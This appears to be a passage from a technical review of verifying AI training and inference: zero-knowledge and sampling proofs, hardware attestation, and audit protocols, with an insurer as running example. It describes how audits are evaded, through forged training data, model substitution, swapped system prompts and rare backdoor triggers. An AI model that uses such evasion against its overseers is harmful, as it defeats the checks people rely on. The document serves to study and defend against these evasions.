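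OVIG also handles hardware noise differently. The committee compares gradients (the directions in which the next update would move the weights) at the recorded checkpoint and at the one it replayed. Su and colleagues measured how far these gradients differ in honest runs on ten types of Nvidia and AMD GPU, and set the limit for the main tests at three times the largest differences. They look at the whole distribution of differences because a single overall distance can hide a large change in a few places.

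They then simulated a provider that nudged the training of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to change its answers in 100 chosen cases. With no check, 86 of the changes succeeded. A version of Choi and colleagues' memorisation test also let 86 through. A distance limit in the style of proof-of-learning stopped them all when the verifier checked single steps, but none when it checked intervals of 2,000 steps. OVIG stopped them all at both lengths. In honest runs with unchanged settings, OVIG wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of the intervals, or up to 1.1 per cent when they reused a limit calibrated on a different data set.

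These results apply only to intervals that the committee opens. Su and colleagues estimate an overhead of 14.3 per cent for a run of a million steps, with checkpoints every 2,000 steps and an audit of 5 per cent of the intervals, or 25 of 500. At that rate, a single false interval goes undetected 95 per cent of the time. OVIG therefore requires the provider to pay a deposit, about $493 in this example, which the provider loses if the committee finds a false interval. This may deter a company that wants to save on computing, but the deposit would have to be far larger to deter someone who badly wants a backdoor in the model.

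OVIG also needs an honest majority on the committee, and the committee has access to the data it replays. The calibrated limit may stop working after a large change in the model, training method or hardware. Training Witnesses keeps the data and training method private and needs no committee, but the verifier has to trust the obfuscated program.

### Proving each training step

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for sampling. The prover commits to the weights and data, writes the training step as a very large set of equations, and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), swapping in a forbidden example, skipping or reordering updates, or changing the settings makes the proof fail except with negligible probability. A replay audit can detect such changes only in the updates it repeats. The proof also hides the examples,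 gradients and optimiser state, so the verifier needs neither the data nor a trusted cluster.

Balan and colleagues note that the training procedure, often a trade secret, remains visible because the proof or the program that checks it contains the procedure. The guarantee applies to the arithmetic in the equations, which usually uses whole numbers or fixed decimals instead of the chip's floating-point numbers. The developer has to train with that arithmetic or accept a small approximation.

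The main obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. *zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, and Liu and Sharma put its proving time at just under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. Current systems handle much larger models, mostly by proving low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) tested this approach on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

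In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) list VeriLoRA's proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Committing to the model takes another 156 to 554 seconds. In their own test, one step on a model with 13 billion parameters and an input of 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds on an 80 GB GPU, so 1,000 such steps would take nearly four days. If the factor of 1,000 applied to a 30-day training run, the proof would take 82 years on the same hardware.

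Much of the computation and memory needed for a proof goes to accounting for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, these values and the proof's working data take up about 2.9 TB, and the step fits on one GPU only because the prover handles the layers one at a time. AI chips are also built for low-precision arithmetic, while proof systems use exact arithmetic on much larger whole numbers. Checking a proof takes less time than producing it. For VeriLoRA, it took 14 to 31 per cent as long.

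Some systems need less computation because they prove less. Xia and colleagues describe one that proves a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation required does not depend on the number of training steps, and the main operations take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. However, the proof does not show which data produced the checkpoint.

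A LoRA proof leaves a similar gap. It can show that the developer fine-tuned a committed base model on committed data, but not how the base model was trained. Training the base model takes most of the computing and data, and none of the systems in Xia and colleagues' comparison proves that stage for a model with billions of parameters.

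## Tying a deployed model to the one that was audited

Customers cannot tell from a verified training record whether the developer is still using the model it describes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose private model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, and customers want to know whether the audited model decided their claims. The insurer does not want to show anyone the model's weights, since competitors could copy them.

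In the usual solution, the insurer first publishes com, a commitment to its weights. The auditor then supplies a set of claims with known correct decisions, and the insurer proves in zero knowledge that the weights in com get at least, say, 95 per cent of them right. If the proof is valid, the auditor signs com. From then on, the insurer attaches a proof of inference to each decision, showing that the weights in com produce that decision from the customer's claim.

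| Step | What others see | What the insurer keeps secret |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | com | The weights and the nonce |
| Audit | com, the test claims with their correct decisions, the pass mark, the proof | The weights, the nonce, the model's decision on each test claim |
| Each decision | com, the proof and, for the customer concerned, the claim and the decision | The weights, the nonce, all intermediate values |

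Both proofs have to refer to the same com. Otherwise the insurer could have a fair model audited and use a biased one on customers, a practice researchers call fairwashing. The auditor's signature stops the insurer from giving customers a com for some other model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed the audit step for private models in general. The developer proves the model's outputs on a whole test set and packages the proofs into an attestation of the model's results.

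### Proving every step of a decision

A full zero-knowledge proof covers the entire calculation from the claim to the decision. Customers don't have to trust the insurer or a chipmaker, only the cryptography and the program that checks the proof. The drawback is computing time, although this has fallen quickly. In September 2026, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* reported that proving a 16-token input to GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters, took 526 seconds on 32 processor threads.

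Two months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for much larger models. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens per second. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. Each proof is 18.78 MB, and a customer can check it in about 21 seconds on one processor thread.

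Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that this speed requires proving 24 requests together. A 1,024-token request, the longest FlashProve accepts, takes about 9 seconds of GPU time to prove in such a batch and about 59 seconds on its own. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, a batched proof costs less than one cent. An insurer could easily afford that for each claim, but a chatbot company with millions of free users probably could not afford it for every request.

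FlashProve's default check covers only one token, the one the model ranks most likely to come next. That is enough for an insurer whose model answers "approve" or "deny" in a single token, but not for a letter explaining the decision. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as if it were a shorter reply.

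Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply in its proof, including the sampling and the point where the model stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, takes 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia workstation-class GPU. That is about 50 times as long as running the model, and it costs 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model. Sable is therefore suitable for open models, but not yet for the insurer's.

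Like most proofs of training, both systems work with whole numbers instead of floating-point arithmetic, so the provider has to convert its model, which changes some of its answers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text collection. The differences matter less on complete tasks. Two converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. Still, the insurer should convert its model before committing to it, so the auditor tests the version customers will get.

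A commitment can also be limited to a certain number of requests. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to prepare one that covers about 16 million requests. After that, the insurer needs a new commitment, and either the auditor must repeat the audit or the insurer must prove that both commitments are to the same weights.

Customers also depend on the software being correct. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean too. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

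### Opening a few steps of the calculation

Commit-and-sample schemes save most of this computing time by checking only a small part of the calculation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the server commit to its execution trace, a list of the values that all the network's neurons took while it computed the answer. In an honest trace, the value of neuron j is

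aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

where the aᵢ are the values of the neurons that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed function. The verifier picks an output neuron at random, has the server open its value and the values that feed into it, and checks the equation against the committed weights. The verifier then moves to one of those inputs, chosen at random, and repeats the check until the path reaches the customer's original data.

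Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons anywhere in the network. They found that two models' traces typically differ only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would often pass even when the answer was false. A path always includes the late layers and ends at data the server cannot change.

They tested the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and the language model Llama-2-7B. It detected every substitution by a model that behaved very differently, and several kinds of forged trace. Proving took milliseconds, while the full cryptographic proofs they compared it with took minutes.

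The guarantee is weaker, though, because it covers only substitutes whose behaviour differs substantially from the committed model's. An insurer that fine-tuned the audited model to be slightly stricter might escape detection. The openings also reveal weights and neuron values, so the insurer could let an auditor make these checks under a confidentiality agreement but could not offer them to every customer.

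Repeated checks partly make up for this weakness. If each check has only a 10 per cent chance of exposing a false decision, 44 independent checks have about a 99 per cent chance of catching an insurer that always cheats. But an insurer that cheats on a single claim will still go undetected 90 per cent of the time.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower overhead. The scheme commits to the calculation in a tree designed for the large arrays of numbers that language models use. On LLaMA2, proving adds 0.97 per cent to the time the model takes to answer, and verification takes 0.12 per cent of that time. The verifier needs neither a GPU nor a rerun of the model. For a ten-second answer, proving would take about a tenth of a second, compared with at least 12 minutes of GPU time at FlashProve's ratio. In tests, the scheme was up to 48 per cent more robust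 to tailored attacks than the best earlier method that needs a GPU for verification. That result covers only the attacks tried, whereas a full proof rules out every attack that does not break the cryptography.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs its model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, commits to the trace, and then proves that randomly chosen parts are correct to within rounding error, without revealing the weights. The default settings are designed to detect cheating only when it affects at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens, so a provider could replace 49 per cent of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering both thresholds to 10 per cent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6.

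### Letting the chip check the weights

With attested hardware, the insurer does not have to prove the calculation. As the server loads the model, a program in a protected part of the chip hashes each block of weights and builds the Merkle root. If the root does not match the one in com, the program does not start the model. If it matches, the chip signs a statement that identifies the program and the root, and the program signs each decision with a key that never leaves the protected memory. The customer only has to check signatures. Hashing a 140 GB model at 2 GB per second would add 70 seconds each time the server starts, and very little after that.

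This method works with the floating-point model that the insurer actually uses, and it keeps the weights private. But someone has to examine the program to make sure it cannot change the weights after checking them, or sign decisions that came from elsewhere. As with any attestation, customers also have to trust the chipmaker and the chip's resistance to tampering, even though the insurer may have the server in its own building. Song adds that the method works only on certain GPUs, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

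The choice depends mainly on how many answers the insurer gives and how much each one matters. Attested hardware is more practical for a busy chat service, while full proofs are already affordable for a few thousand claims a day. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research group FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### Passing the audit with forged training data

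No matter how the insurer proves its decisions, customers learn only that they are dealing with the model that passed the audit. Luck and colleagues show that a very bad model can pass if the insurer sees the test claims before committing to its model.

The attack changes only the training data. Suppose one test claim is for €2,000 of storm damage and should be approved. The insurer adds this claim to its training data marked "approve", then adds near-copies marked "deny", such as the same claim for €1,999 and for €2,001. It adds two near-copies for every feature of every test claim, so 1,000 test claims with 20 features each produce 40,000 near-copies.

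The insurer then trains a decision tree until it fits all this data. A decision tree is a model that applies a series of simple checks to each claim to reach an answer. Luck and colleagues prove that the tree will get every test claim right and approve a new claim only if it is almost identical to one of them.

A proof of training would not expose this, because the insurer trained the model correctly on the data it committed to. Comparing the training data with the test data does not help much either. If the insurer adds enough copies of the test claims to the training data, the averages of the two sets become so close that Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages, does not detect one.

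Luck and colleagues tried the attack on six public data sets, including census, credit and criminal justice records. They used 1,000 test examples for most of the data sets and kept 30 per cent of the data to test the models afterwards. In this version, they also reversed the labels in the rest of the training data to make the models as inaccurate as possible. One model was over 99 per cent accurate in the audit but under 30 per cent accurate on fresh samples from the same source, where random guessing would have been about 50 per cent accurate. The attack also worked when the developer knew only a small part of the test data.

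A similar attack defeats fairness audits that compare how often the model gives a favourable answer to men and to women. The forged models showed almost no gap on the test data and almost the largest possible gap afterwards. A third attack weakens differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to protect individual records. The developer puts several copies of a person's record into the training data, so noise calibrated for one copy is too weak to hide that person. This attack requires no knowledge of the test data.

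The formal results for accuracy apply to decision trees. Luck and colleagues have only preliminary evidence for neural networks and did not test large language models.

They also examined nine published schemes for cryptographic audits and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three, as published, are vulnerable to forged data. The descriptions of another three omit details such as when the developer sees the test data, but these schemes would be vulnerable if they used public data sets, as the descriptions suggest. The cryptography in all of these schemes works as intended, but it proves only that a committed model gets a certain score on a certain data set, and an auditor wants to know more than that.

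### Drawing the test after the commitment

The remedy is to make the test data independent of the model and its training data. In the protocol that Luck and colleagues propose, the insurer commits to its model before the auditor draws the test claims at random. The auditor then sends the claims to the insurer, which proves its score as before. The insurer can still forge its training data, but it can't tailor the forgery to the test claims because it doesn't know them when it commits.

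The auditor can then calculate how many claims the test needs. For n claims drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than δ:

P(|measured − true| > δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

For a margin of 2 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence, δ is 0.02 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.01. This gives

n ≥ ln(200) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 6,623

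If the model gets 97 per cent of 6,623 fresh claims right, the auditor can be 99 per cent confident that its true accuracy is between 95 and 99 per cent. The number of claims needed doesn't depend on the size of the model or on how many customers the insurer has. Halving the margin from 2 points to 1 would take four times as many claims, about 26,500.

An auditor who wants to guarantee 95 per cent accuracy therefore has to set the pass mark at 97 per cent. An honest insurer whose model has a true accuracy of 96 per cent would almost certainly fail, even though the model meets the 95 per cent standard, while one whose model has a true accuracy of 98 per cent would almost certainly pass.

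Proving the results is feasible even for a large model. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about 17 hours to prove 6,623 claims of 1,024 tokens each. Determining the correct decision for each claim may be harder. If an expert needs 20 minutes per claim, labeling the test set takes about 2,200 hours, so auditors will be tempted to reuse it.

Reusing the test claims in a second audit would break the guarantee, because Hoeffding's inequality requires the model to be independent of the sample. The insurer needs the claims to produce its proof, so it knows all of them by the end of the first audit. It can then train its next model to do well on them, so committing to that model before the second audit would not make it independent of the sample.

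Even with fresh data, repeated attempts can get a bad model through. If a bad model has a 1 per cent chance of passing each time, an insurer that submits 100 bad models has a 63 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The auditor should therefore record failed attempts in a public log and make the test stricter as failures accumulate.

Luck and colleagues suggest two other ways to avoid giving the insurer an old test. The auditor and the insurer could use secure multiparty computation to calculate the score together without showing each other their data, although this requires more computation. Or the auditor could keep testing the model on customers' new claims, which arrive every day after the insurer has committed, but the auditor would still have to find out the correct decisions. A single audit covers only claims like those the auditor sampled, whereas continued testing would also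 show whether the model has become less accurate because the claims have changed, for example after a flood.

### Prompts, filters, tools and rare triggers

A commitment to the weights covers only part of the system that makes the decision. If the insurer uses a language model, it probably adds a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) to every claim. It could use a neutral prompt in the audit and later tell the same model to deny any claim without an original receipt, and the weights would still match the commitment com.

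To prevent this, the insurer must also commit to the prompt, and the audit must use it. In Song's design, the commitment covers hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token. The proof for each reply shows, without revealing them, that the provider used both.

Other software can change the result after the model has finished. A filter might turn every approval above €10,000 into a denial. Customers can detect this by comparing the letter they receive with the model's original answer, provided the proof covers that answer. If the filter is itself a model, Song would have the provider commit to it separately.

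Tools are harder to cover. Suppose the model looks up weather records and denies a storm claim because the records show a calm day. A proof can show that the model received those records and processed them correctly, but not that the records are accurate. Song explicitly excludes the accuracy of tool outputs from the guarantee.

Random test claims are also unlikely to reveal behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. Suppose the insurer has trained its model to deny every claim that mentions a certain repair shop, and one claim in 10,000 does. A test of 6,623 claims has about a 48 per cent chance of including at least one such claim. Even then, one wrong decision lowers measured accuracy by only 0.015 percentage points, so the model will almost certainly pass. If the trigger is a code that a dishonest employee adds to fraudulent claims to get them approved, an ordinary sample may never contain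 it.

The commitment becomes useful if somebody later discovers the trigger, because the insurer cannot substitute a clean model under the same com, and customers who kept their proofs can show that the certified model denied their claims.
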